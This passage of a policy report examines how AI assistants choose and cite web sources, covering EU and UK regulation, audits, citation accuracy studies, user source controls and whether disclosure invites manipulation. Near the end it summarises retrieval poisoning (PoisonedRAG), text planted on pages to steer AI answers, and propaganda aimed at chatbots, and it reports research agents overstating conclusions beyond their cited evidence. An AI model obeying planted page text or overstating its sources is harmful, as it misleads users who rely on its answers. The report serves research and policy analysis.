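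In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the EU regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital law. The Commission argued that newer laws, including the Digital Services Act, had largely overtaken the regulation. Repeal requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The Commission's argument is weak for search engines, because the corresponding article of the Digital Services Act does not cover them. Google would still have a duty to rank fairly and transparently under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest "gatekeepers". OpenAI would have no such duty unless the Commission also designated ChatGPT under that law, a possibility that Vermeulen and Lemoine say "no longer looks far-fetched". Without Article 5 of the regulation, the EU would depend almost entirely on inspectors to find out how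 ChatGPT ranks its sources.

### Keeping up with the system

An inspector who reads a report every six or twelve months may be reading about a system that has since changed. Resoneo's finding about how free ChatGPT accounts retrieve pages became outdated in about six weeks. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association whose members include Google, told the CMA that search is poorly suited to third-party audits because it changes quickly compared with financial accounts, and auditors might have to revise their standards repeatedly.

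The CMA originally proposed an independent audit of Google, with support from publishers and companies such as Skyscanner and Trainline. Google replied that teaching an outsider how its systems work would take a lot of effort, and offered to audit itself under the CMA's supervision. The CMA included neither audit in the final rule and instead asked Google for a written plan describing its internal policies, how it will monitor and enforce them, and who will oversee this. The CMA can still commission an expert report or open an investigation if it has doubts.

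Frequent changes to how an assistant chooses sources need not rule out audits. A company's bank balance also changes every day, so auditors check its records and the controls on who can alter them. An auditor of an assistant could likewise check whether staff recorded each change to a blocklist, who approved it, and whether anyone tested its effect on the sites involved. Google Search already undergoes yearly audits under the Digital Services Act, although these test its compliance with that law, not whether each site's ranking is fair.

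The method depends on the provider keeping old versions of its instructions and model weights. To find out why ChatGPT omitted a newspaper in March, an inspector needs the versions OpenAI was using then. The Digital Services Act requires companies to keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years, but those documents may well not include every system prompt. A regulator that wants to reconstruct particular answers will have to ask specifically for the old instructions and weights while they still exist.

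Records also help only with rules that somebody wrote. If a model learned during training to prefer government websites, the log would have no entry for that preference, and an inspector would have to run test questions, as outside researchers do. The inspector would still have an advantage over them, because the provider could run the same questions with an instruction removed or a weight set to zero and show the difference.

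### Providers that nobody inspects

Britain's requirements apply only to Google. The EU's strictest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users, and the August announcement named ChatGPT as the only AI assistant. A provider such as Perplexity could therefore have a secret allowlist that no inspector has a legal duty to read.

A user threshold is sensible because audits are expensive and a bias in an assistant with 150 million users affects far more people than the same bias in one with a million. But the number of users is a poor guide to how much harm a source policy could do. An assistant used by 20,000 doctors to check doses, or by most of the journalists in a small country, would fall far below the EU's threshold.

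Large customers could do some of the inspecting themselves. A hospital buying an assistant could insist on seeing its medical allowlist under a confidentiality agreement, much as companies already ask their suppliers for security audits. Individual users and small publishers lack that bargaining power, so when dealing with small providers they would have to rely on published standards, the sources shown with each answer and, in the EU, Article 5 while it remains in force.

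Some participants at the CMA's February meeting suggested wider confidential disclosure, asking whether Google could give fuller information only to verified publishers. Officials doubted that they could define "verified publisher" and worried that established publishers would gain an advantage over new ones. Information shared with several thousand publishers would also leak, as Google's rater manual did when it was confidential.

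### Why believe the inspector?

The dispute over Reddit shows that a reassuring verdict can mean little. A few publishers told the CMA that Google had raised Reddit's ranking after the two companies signed a data deal in 2024. Google answered that it had begun favouring user-generated content in November 2023 and that the update was not specific to Reddit. It added that the CMA had spent 12 months gathering data, documents and explanations from Google's engineers and executives, and had found no evidence of unfair ranking. Google argued that this proved a regulator could verify its conduct.

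Two weeks earlier, the CMA had told 43 businesses and seven trade associations that the same investigation had found no direct evidence of systematic discrimination, but that it had not tested Google's algorithms to check or examined the Reddit example. Both descriptions are accurate, but a publisher who heard only that a year-long investigation had found nothing would naturally assume that the CMA had done those checks.

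Google's timing argument is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a second boost after the contract. Outsiders have argued about this for two years. A confidential inspector could settle it in an afternoon by searching the ranking rules for Reddit's address and reading when and why anyone added it. But the answer would persuade other publishers only if they knew that the inspector had made that search.

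The inspected company can also influence the inspection. Google proposed the 15-day notice period, the threshold of 50 complaints and an exemption of up to six months for new features, and the CMA adopted all three, with tighter limits on the exemption. The CMA also dropped the independent audit that Google opposed. It did not grant Google's requests for annual reports from the start, or for the exceptions to disclosure to be written into the requirement rather than into notes that the regulator can revise. Each concession has a reasonable explanation, and the CMA published its reasons. But it cites unpublished submissions for several of Google's arguments, so publishers cannot read everything that persuaded it.

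Having more than one inspector would help, because one may notice another's mistake. The EU's system has an auditor, a regulator and independent researchers. The auditor is the least independent because the company chooses and pays it, although the law limits what other work it can do for the company and bars fees that depend on the result. Researchers have the strongest incentive to report a problem, and because they must publish their findings, confidential data can at least lead to public findings.

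Regulators could also publish more than their conclusions without revealing the ranking rules. The CMA could state how many ranking rules name individual sites, what purposes those rules serve, how many of the sites belong to Google's commercial partners, and which tests its staff ran. Supplement sellers would not learn from this where to plant an article, but publishers suspicious of Google would learn much more than they would from a statement that Google had complied.

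## The case for showing sources with each answer and letting users choose

Supporters of per-answer disclosure want the provider to show users which pages the assistant searched, read and cited for each answer. Someone who asks whether sertraline is safe in pregnancy gains little from an audit that may not be published until years later. Some supporters also want users to set their own rules for which sources the assistant uses. A user who can tell the assistant to prefer a national health service and ignore forums depends less on the provider's preferences, whether or not the provider publishes them.

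Most assistants already link to sources, so this case is largely for extending that practice. The usefulness of the links depends on whether they match what the assistant read and whether users look at them.

### Found, opened, used and cited

An assistant can have four different relationships with a web page:

- It finds a page when a search returns it, usually as a title and a short extract.
- It opens a page when it loads the text of the page itself.
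- It uses a page when something on the page affects the answer.
- It cites a page when it links to it in the answer.

A page doesn't have to pass through these stages in order. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited in its research reports. For a page it didn't open, the extract may have been enough to support the sentence, but the model could not have seen a warning further down the page.

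A provider can record which pages its assistant found, opened and cited. It is much harder to establish which pages the assistant used in its answer, because a model can combine several pages with what it learned in training. Outsiders can only estimate this by comparing the answer with the pages.

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with real conversations. They collected records donated by 613 users of four assistants, which contained 171,264 conversations along with the searches, results and citations.

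| Assistant | Average number of results per request | Share of results cited |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43.2 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 16.6 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 40.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 14.4 | 34.1% |

An assistant that finds 43 pages should discard the irrelevant ones, so a low share is not necessarily a fault. It is more worrying when an assistant finds pages that support its answer and does not cite them. Amani and colleagues split the answers into single claims and had AI models check each claim against the text of the pages. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in uncited results, depending on the assistant and on whether the team used donated conversations or its own tests. These figures probably overstate how often the assistants failed to credit a page they used, because if five health sites give the same advice about sertraline, an assistant may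 have taken it from any of them or from its training.

At least 15% of claims had no support in any page the assistant found. Those claims were the least accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation beside them. Marking unsupported sentences would therefore warn users about the least accurate parts of an answer, which a longer list of links would not do.

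#### When the log is selective

These comparisons depend on records that the providers supply. Logs released by the website where Yang studied news citations show how misleading such records can be. The logs cover 13,929 answers given in March and April 2025 by 11 search models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google, and list the pages each model visited. The gap for each answer is the number of listed pages it did not cite.

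Perplexity's models listed a median of ten pages and left five uncited. Google's Gemini models gave no citation in the text of 92% of their answers and listed no search in 34%. Yang found many citations from Google's models on the same website, so the 92% figure depends on what counts as a citation. A statistical model fitted to these logs predicts about three uncited pages for Perplexity and Gemini on a typical question about current affairs, but only 0.18 for OpenAI.

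OpenAI's near-perfect result is probably an artifact of incomplete logs. About 7% of the pages its models cited were missing from the logs, which suggests that OpenAI trimmed them to little more than the cited pages. A provider that hides the pages it read but did not cite will score better on this measure than one that lists them all.

The size of the gap between the pages an assistant visits and the pages it cites is partly a design decision. When answering the same question, one version of Perplexity's model added about 0.19 citations for each extra page it visited, and another added about 0.45. Providers could also record much more than they show. Logs that follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, can include each page's address and relevance score from the first search to the final answer. Anyone with such a log could see which high-scoring pages the assistant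 did not use. They would still need someone with inside access, such as a regulator, to confirm that the log was complete.

Completeness also makes the list harder to read. *Sources of Truth* (2026) examined 1,140 answers to mental health questions from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. The median number of citations was between 10 and 12 for each product, but ChatGPT's average was 32 because a few answers had very long lists. The ten longest lists all came from ChatGPT's answers to questions about medication or treatment guidelines. ChatGPT also cited nothing in 14.5% of its answers, compared with 7.1% for AI Overviews and 0.3% for Perplexity. The person asking about sertraline might therefore get no links, or far more than anyone would check.

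### Do the cited pages support the answer?

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a quotation. The researchers took one excerpt from each of ten articles from 20 publishers, choosing only excerpts for which Google returned the original among its first three results. They gave every excerpt to every tool, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%.

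The tools rarely indicated uncertainty. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 responses. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages. A publisher's contract with an AI company did not guarantee correct credit. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner has a deal with OpenAI, and did not link to it.

Few people use an assistant to trace a quotation, and all eight tools have changed greatly since then. Broken links have become less common. For *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then retrieved the pages the reports cited. Among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the cited page supported the specific facts in only 39% to 77% of cases.

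Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could search or open pages. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links remained valid and relevant. A user who takes a long list of working links as a sign of careful research would therefore place more trust in less reliable reports.

The test was strict because the team applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even though it may have belonged only to the last one. Other methods give quite different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes one benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research tool to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. A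 provider that advertised 90% citation accuracy would tell users very little unless it also published its method.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested newer models for a subtler fault, overstated conclusions. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited pages for support and another looked for anything that limited or contradicted it. A third model then judged whether the conclusion was stronger than the evidence. It found a material overstatement in about a quarter of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about half of those from Claude Opus 5.5 and at least 85% of those from Gemini Deep Research. Suppose that the cited reviews report reassuring evidence about taking a drug early in pregnancy but less reassuring evidence about taking it near the birth. An answer that calls the drug safe would have some support in every review, and a reader who opened only one link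 might see only the reassuring part.

Citing sources more often also doesn't necessarily make an assistant more accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time.

Some errors come from the cited page itself. Public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers about the news in mid-2025 and found a significant problem in 45% of them, according to the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). In one example, Microsoft's Copilot stated that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join. It accurately cited a 2023 story by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, but Sweden had joined in 2024. Showing the publication date beside the link would have helped the reader more than showing other pages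 that Copilot had found.

### Accurate citations from interested sources

A page can support an answer and still mislead if its author has an interest that the reader doesn't know about. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that recommends a product based on a review by a paid affiliate, who earns money when readers buy it. The assistant could report the review perfectly and pass a test of citation accuracy, but the reader would still mistake an advertisement for independent advice.

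Their proposed audit asks four questions about each source and answer:

- Does the source have a relationship with the subject of the question?
- Does the answer adopt the source's claim?
- Would the relationship change how a reader interprets the claim?
- Does the answer disclose the relationship adequately?

The auditor records an omission only if the first three answers are yes and the fourth is no. If any answer is unknown, the case remains unresolved. The auditor would not record an omission if the assistant took the list of ingredients from a manufacturer's page about sertraline and named the company, but would if the assistant repeated the company's judgment that the drug was safe without attributing it.

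The rule about unknowns matters most for anything shown to users. Each question can be answered yes, no or unknown, which gives 81 possible combinations, and 65 of them include at least one unknown. An ordinary interface can't show these unknowns. If it labels some sources as sponsored, readers will assume that the others are independent, when the provider may just not have found a connection.

The team wrote a program that applied the rule correctly to all 81 combinations, but only on invented records that already included answers to the four questions. The team has not yet tested whether people or models can answer those questions reliably for real web pages. Ownership is sometimes public, but payments to reviewers often are not, so a provider could not disclose every interest from the pages alone.

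### Letting users set the rules

With per-answer disclosure, users learn about an assistant's choice of sources after the assistant has made it. Several companies let people influence that choice beforehand, but the most powerful controls are for developers or search engine users.

| Control | Who sets it | What it does | Who can see the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain filters in OpenAI's and Anthropic's search tools | Developers | Limit a search to named sites or exclude them | The developer |
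| Google's preferred sources | Users of Google Search | Show chosen outlets more often among top news stories | The user |
| Brave's Goggles | Anyone who writes or selects a set of rules | Raise, lower or remove sites in Brave's results | Anyone, if the author makes the rules public |
| Kagi's site settings | Subscribers | Block, lower, raise or pin a site | The subscriber, with totals published by Kagi |

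Google introduced preferred sources in 2025. Someone who selects a local newspaper sees it more often in "Top stories" when it has recently covered the subject of the search. This gives users a little control over how sources are weighted in their own results, though Google still decides how large the boost is and continues to show other outlets.

Goggles come closer to a published source policy. Each one is a text file of instructions to boost, downrank or discard particular sites. A Goggle can also discard every site it doesn't mention, which makes it an allowlist. A group of midwives could publish a Goggle for questions about pregnancy, and a critic could copy the file, change the sites and publish a rival version. Brave, which supplies Claude's search results, also accepts Goggles from developers who use its index, so an assistant that uses Brave's index could let users choose one.

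Kagi, an ad-free subscription search engine, lets users block, lower, raise or pin individual sites in their results, and publishes totals for the sites they most often adjust in each way. Pinterest has long been among the most blocked and Wikipedia among the most pinned. The totals show which sites users prefer, but nothing about Kagi's own ranking rules.

All these controls work only on pages the search company already has. A user could give the BBC the highest weight in an assistant and still never see it if the BBC had blocked the crawler. The provider's own exclusions also still apply, and a user can't overrule a blocklist without knowing it exists. Filters may also fail, as one developer reported of OpenAI's.

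Letting users choose sources can also make answers less accurate. Someone who distrusts doctors could pin sites that sell supplements, and the assistant would then cite those sites in a confident answer about sertraline. An assistant's answer adds authority to the sites it cites, so a provider has good reason to keep some minimum standards for medical questions whatever the user selects, even if, as supporters can reply, such a person could visit the sites anyway.

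The evidence on how people use these controls comes mainly from enthusiasts. Google reported in December 2025 that people had selected nearly 90,000 different preferred sources, and that after choosing a site they clicked on it twice as often on average. People choose outlets they already like, so the feature may not have caused all of that increase. Kagi's subscribers pay for search partly because they want this kind of control, and most users of free assistants have shown no comparable interest.

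### How often people look

Researchers at the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that these people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. They stopped browsing after 26% of those visits, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. The study counted clicks on only the first three cited links, so it missed some clicks, though probably few.

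ChatGPT sends people to other sites somewhat more often, but still rarely. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed American households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. People visited an outside site from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and from 31.1% of Google searches. The ChatGPT figure is lower partly because many sessions involved no search and so offered no sources to open. About three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in the ten months.

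People say they check sources more often than this. Press Gazette reports that 42% of those who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original sources. Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) gives a figure of 4% from the same survey because it counts all respondents, most of whom don't get news from chatbots. Amy Ross Arguedas, one of the survey's authors, warned that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds best. In an Ipsos survey for British online publishers, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

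People who are asked to check an answer don't necessarily look at its sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave 12 students answers from nine assistants and asked them to judge whether each was accurate. ChatGPT's references received the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction stayed high even with assistants whose references were poor. The sample is tiny, but these students had a reason to check that most users lack.

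Click counts don't measure how much readers learn from seeing a source's name, such as that of a national health service, without opening the page. If most people use citations this way, the name needs to be a reliable guide to the answer, and the tests of citation accuracy suggest it often isn't. Relying on the name alone also helps explain why adding references made people trust wrong answers more in the experiment by Aral and colleagues.

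### What labels change

Labels take less effort to use than links because readers don't have to open anything. The best evidence comes from a field experiment on news, *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022). The researchers randomly encouraged some Americans to install a browser extension from NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to rate news sites. The extension put a coloured shield beside links in search results and social media feeds, green for generally reliable sites and red for unreliable ones.

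The team surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the browsing of 968. After about three weeks, it detected no average change in how much news people read from unreliable sites, and the labels did not make people noticeably better at recognising false claims about Covid. It found some evidence that the heaviest readers of unreliable news improved. Most participants rarely visited such sites to begin with, so the labels could change little for them.

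People who see a red shield in a list of search results can pick another link, but an AI assistant has already chosen the sources for its answer. If the shield appeared beside a sentence in that answer, users would see that the assistant had relied on a site its own provider distrusted, and they would reasonably ask why. Labels on answers may therefore change providers' choices more than readers' habits, but the NewsGuard experiment can't show whether that would happen.

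Research on labels within AI answers is at an earlier stage. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) used interviews to explore several designs. In one, clicking a citation opened a panel with an excerpt from the page and its exact address. In another, a button marked "Researched" showed how many sources the chatbot had consulted. The excerpt seems more promising for accuracy because it puts the evidence beside the claim, so the reader doesn't have to search the page for it. Labels like those IPPR proposes would need a test like Aslett's, with real users over several weeks, to show whether they change what people believe.

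### Disclosure for the few who check

Supporters of per-answer disclosure can accept all this evidence and reply that most people never read company accounts or food safety reports either, but still benefit because journalists, researchers and competitors do. On this view, the 1% who click matter less than the few people who collect thousands of answers and look for patterns.

Nearly every test of citation accuracy described in this report relied on links that providers displayed, and the researchers could not have found the unsupported claims without them. Researchers who collect links from many answers can also find patterns that a person reading one answer would have no reason to notice. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results of ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. The cause might be a blocklist at Anthropic, Brave's index, or the two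 sites blocking a crawler, but a journalist who knows about the absence can ask Anthropic which it is.

Researchers need records from the product people use. When Jiang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's website with OpenAI's developer interface, the interface only partly reproduced the sources that the website found and cited. The two matched better on sites than on individual pages. Researchers who tested only the developer interface could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about a particular article.

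Providers can also remove the evidence, as OpenAI did when it stopped sending the pipeline labels. Donated conversations are a partial substitute, but they are private, so other researchers cannot download Amani's data and repeat the analysis. Providers could make this work much easier by letting users export a list of the pages found, opened and cited for each answer, separately from the conversation. Researchers would still have to protect these lists, because a list of pages about antidepressants and pregnancy could reveal nearly as much about a user as the question itself.

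Collecting answers works best for large sites. Reddit's absence from Claude's results stood out because other assistants found it constantly. If a maternity charity's website were missing from all four assistants' results, researchers might collect thousands of answers and see no sign that anything was missing.

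## Does disclosure make retrieval easier to manipulate?

A supplement seller can work out which sites to imitate from the same records that researchers use to find a bias in an assistant's sources. Providers object that if they published a source policy, the seller would not even need to study the records, and British and EU law both let companies withhold information for this reason. The objection is strongest when manipulators could not discover a rule themselves but could easily exploit it once they knew it.

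### What a secret is worth

In an example with invented figures, a supplement seller would gain 100 if an assistant cited its page. The assistant favours pages with a certain signal, which the seller could fake for 30. The seller doesn't know what the signal is, and a guess would be right 20% of the time. Guessing would bring in 20 on average and cost 30, so the seller would lose 10 on average. If the provider published the signal, the seller could fake it and make 70 after costs.

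The seller can weaken the apparent protection of secrecy by asking the assistant test questions and studying the pages it cites. Suppose each query has an independent 20% chance of revealing the signal. Ten queries would all fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the seller would find the signal about 89% of the time. If it fakes the signal only after finding it, its expected gain is 0.89 × 70, or about 62, before the cost of the queries. Publication would add only about 8 to that.

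The results change with the cost of faking the signal:

| Cost of faking | Blind guess | Ten test queries | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gains 10 | Gains about 80 | Gains 90 |
| 30 | Loses 10 | Gains about 62 | Gains 70 |
| 150 | Loses 130 | Not worth faking | Not worth faking |

Suppose a seller gains 100 by faking the right signal and has a one in five chance of guessing which signal that is. If faking costs 150, the seller would lose 50 even with full knowledge, so disclosure makes no difference. If it costs 10, sellers will fake signals even when they have to guess, and secrecy only reduces how many choose the right one. Secrecy deters sellers who can only guess when faking costs between 20 and 100. It deters sellers who can test the system only if the tests are expensive or reveal little. The risk from disclosure therefore depends on the cost of faking the signal and of testing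 the system.

Probing a real assistant is easy enough that Green completed nearly 10,000 ChatGPT runs for a single study. It is less certain what a manipulator would learn, since Mohanadasan misread the labrador label in data he had examined closely. But a seller can publish several versions of a page and keep whichever one the assistant cites, without understanding the rule behind the choice. The links beside each answer show which version was cited, so per-answer disclosure, which most providers already offer, may help manipulators more than published criteria would.

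The example leaves out the number of sellers. Each seller that probes the system has to spend its own time and money, whereas publication would inform all of them at once, including those who would never have tested it. Secrecy may therefore reduce total manipulation even if it can't stop a determined manipulator.

### Rules that anticipate faking

Computer scientists call this problem "strategic classification". *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats it as a game in which a player called Jury publishes a rule f and a player called Contestant responds. Contestant has features x and can change them to y at a cost of c(x, y). The rule gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so Contestant chooses the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). Changing from a rejected x to an accepted y is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2. Jury wants to accept the contestants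 who deserved acceptance before they changed their features.

In their example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well, and parents respond by buying books that no one reads. The school can still use the number of books if it allows for this. Suppose it wants families that start with at least 100 books, and no family can afford to buy more than 50. It can require 150, which rules out a family that starts with 90, but a family that starts with 100 then has to waste money on 50 more to qualify.

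Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. They used spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, to test a classifier that anticipates gaming. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. They accept that some decisions may still need secrecy.

Keeping such a rule secret can make it less accurate. If the school hides its bar of 150, a family with 100 books may not buy more, and the school will reject a child it wanted. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate when applicants respond to their own estimate of a rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the rule itself. In simulations based on 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, applicants inferred the rule from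 earlier decisions. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions and about 4 points when they had seen 4,096.

The result depends on the lender having set a high bar because it expected applicants to know about it. In other cases, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy helped. Their model therefore doesn't show that AI providers should publish their rules, but it identifies a drawback of secrecy that providers rarely mention. For example, a maternity charity with an excellent page may guess wrongly about how an assistant chooses sources, while a supplement seller pays a consultant who has tested the assistant.

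An experiment in Kenya provides better evidence of how real people respond to disclosure. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports the results from 1,557 people who had an app record how they used their smartphones. The researchers offered some of them up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income, and varied how much they knew about the rule behind the guess. Disclosure reduced the performance of standard rules by an average of 23%, compared with about 8% for a rule designed to withstand manipulation.

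The more robust rule accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change. Participants could increase their outgoing calls and messages more easily than their incoming ones, which depend on other people. Similarly, a website can change its own text more easily than what independent sites say about it. A provider that relied mainly on independent reputation could probably disclose more, although websites also buy links and favourable mentions.

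### The legal argument about gaming

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as changing one's behaviour to alter an algorithm's estimate without changing the quality being estimated. By this definition, strapping a fitness tracker to a dog to improve a health score is gaming, but exercising more is not. Besides revealing less, designers can respond by making the model more complex, changing it often or using features that people can't easily alter.

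Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that companies and governments exaggerate the threat of gaming. People can't change some of the features an algorithm uses, and can change others only with great difficulty. Disclosing obvious features tells nobody anything new. People also usually need to know how an algorithm combines its features to game it, so a company can often name the features without giving their weights. Banks do this with credit scores, and applicants who respond by paying their debts on time become better borrowers.

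Cofone and Strandburg's conclusion is hard to apply to web pages because they mostly discuss job applicants, borrowers and defendants, who can't easily change their employment history or income. A website owner can rewrite a page in minutes and create a hundred more. Cofone and Strandburg also expect decision-makers to defend against manipulation by checking facts with third parties, but a search engine gets much of its information about a page from the page itself.

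Their distinction between gaming and improvement is still useful. If OpenAI announced that ChatGPT prefers health pages reviewed by a doctor, some clinics would hire a reviewer, which would help patients, but some supplement sellers would invent one. The announcement would do more good than harm if OpenAI checked that the reviewers existed. If it only checked that a page named a reviewer, the harm would probably be greater.

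Cofone and Strandburg also warn that decision-makers may exaggerate the threat of gaming to avoid scrutiny. An AI provider that favoured its business partners could give the same public reason for secrecy as one that was fighting spam.

Secrecy also leaves some publishers better informed than others. Consultants in generative engine optimisation run tests and sell what they learn. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, object to gaming sold as a service partly because "pay-to-win" is unfair to those who can't pay. Publishing the criteria would give small publishers some of this knowledge for free, although richer companies could still afford to do more with it.

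### Experiments on AI answers

*GEO* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on generative engine optimisation, assembled 10,000 queries, gave a language model five Google results for each and rewrote a page in one of nine ways. It measured how much of the answer drew on that page, giving more weight to earlier sentences. Adding quotations, statistics or references raised this measure by roughly 30% to 40%, while stuffing the page with keywords did little or nothing.

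When pages added references, sites that Google ranked fifth more than doubled their visibility on average, while the top-ranked site lost about 30%. A small charity could benefit from this as much as a spammer. Adding true statistics makes a page more useful, but invented ones might increase its visibility just as much.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto and colleagues, 2025) later found much weaker effects when it tested such methods on question answering and product recommendation. Most didn't work, and many made a page less prominent. Moving a page nearer the top of the material the model received helped much more. This fits Chen and Koudas's finding that one OpenAI model cited the same source more often when it came first. The gains also shrank as more sites used the methods, because an answer has room for only a few sources.

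The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so the later one doesn't simply refute the earlier one. But even the larger effects in *GEO* apply only to pages the search has already found. The experiment didn't test whether rewriting a page made the search more likely to find it.

Tannenbaum has some evidence that getting found matters more. His company examined 34,960 answers from GPT and Gemini to questions that didn't name the brand it was tracking. GPT mentioned the brand in 2.8% of answers when neither the brand nor its website appeared in the visible search, and in 49.0% when it cited the brand's own site without having searched for the brand by name. Well-known brands may be more likely to have their sites cited and to be mentioned, but the pattern also held when he compared repeated runs of the same question.

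By contrast, the wording of a page was a poor guide to whether GPT would cite its site. Tannenbaum scored how closely one organisation's pages matched each of 199 prompts. The match predicted citations of the organisation's site with a score of 0.545 for GPT and 0.641 for Gemini, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The pages were collected more than two months after the answers, which may have weakened the result. He also describes a 2026 experiment by Bajemon and Rochet in which a page's general quality score was a weak predictor of the order of citations, and its relevance to the question was a better one.

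If no general formula for getting a page chosen works well, a provider that publishes its criteria reveals less that manipulators can use. People who pay for advice on getting their pages chosen may also be getting advice that has little effect.

Deliberate attacks have produced larger effects. In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou and colleagues, 2024), researchers added five false texts per target question to a collection of millions, and the system gave the false answer about 90% of the time. The attack worked even without access to the internal settings of the system that searched the collection. In one respect, the attack was easier than it would be on the open web, because the collection didn't rank texts by their publishers' reputation.

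Attackers can also include text addressed to the model instead of the reader. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on Bing and Perplexity. It describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller has a reason to attack and the answers get worse for everyone if they all do.

A 2026 Cornell Tech study suggests that the problem persists in AI research agents, which search many pages to write a report. According to Truelogic's *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge*, 13 words of planted text put a recommendation into 38% to 51% of research sessions. The researchers found no reliable defence that didn't also make the results worse.

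None of these experiments compared a published rule with a secret one. They suggest that changing the words on a page is often easy enough to try without inside information, while making a new site look trustworthy to a search engine is harder. A disclosure that helps only with wording would therefore add little to what manipulators already do, but one that revealed an easy way to make a new site look trustworthy could do much more damage.

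### Propaganda on neglected topics

The Pravda network is the best-known campaign accused of targeting AI systems. It consists of well over a hundred websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Because the sites attract few human readers, researchers suspected that they were aimed mainly at software.

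In March 2025 NewsGuard published a test of ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. It tested each claim with three prompts: a neutral question, a leading question and a request to produce disinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of the 450 responses, and seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly.

A study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok published that August in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* (Alyukov and colleagues, 2025) found much less. About 5% of responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, often while describing the claims as disputed. These references appeared mainly when a question closely matched a narrow claim that reputable outlets had barely covered. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a "data void", a subject with few reliable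 pages, and that there was little evidence of successful manipulation.

The two results are compatible. NewsGuard chose claims that the network had promoted and included hostile requests, so its figure measures how chatbots perform in difficult cases, not how often users encounter propaganda. NewsGuard also sells its ratings to technology companies and benefits when the danger seems large. But a data void doesn't rule out manipulation. A propagandist can deliberately publish on subjects that nobody else covers, and this works because there are no competing sources.

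The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. It found in October 2025 that about 18% of the answers cited media linked to the Russian state. The share depended on how the question was asked, rising from about 11% for neutral questions to almost a quarter for those that asked for material to support a pro-Russian claim.

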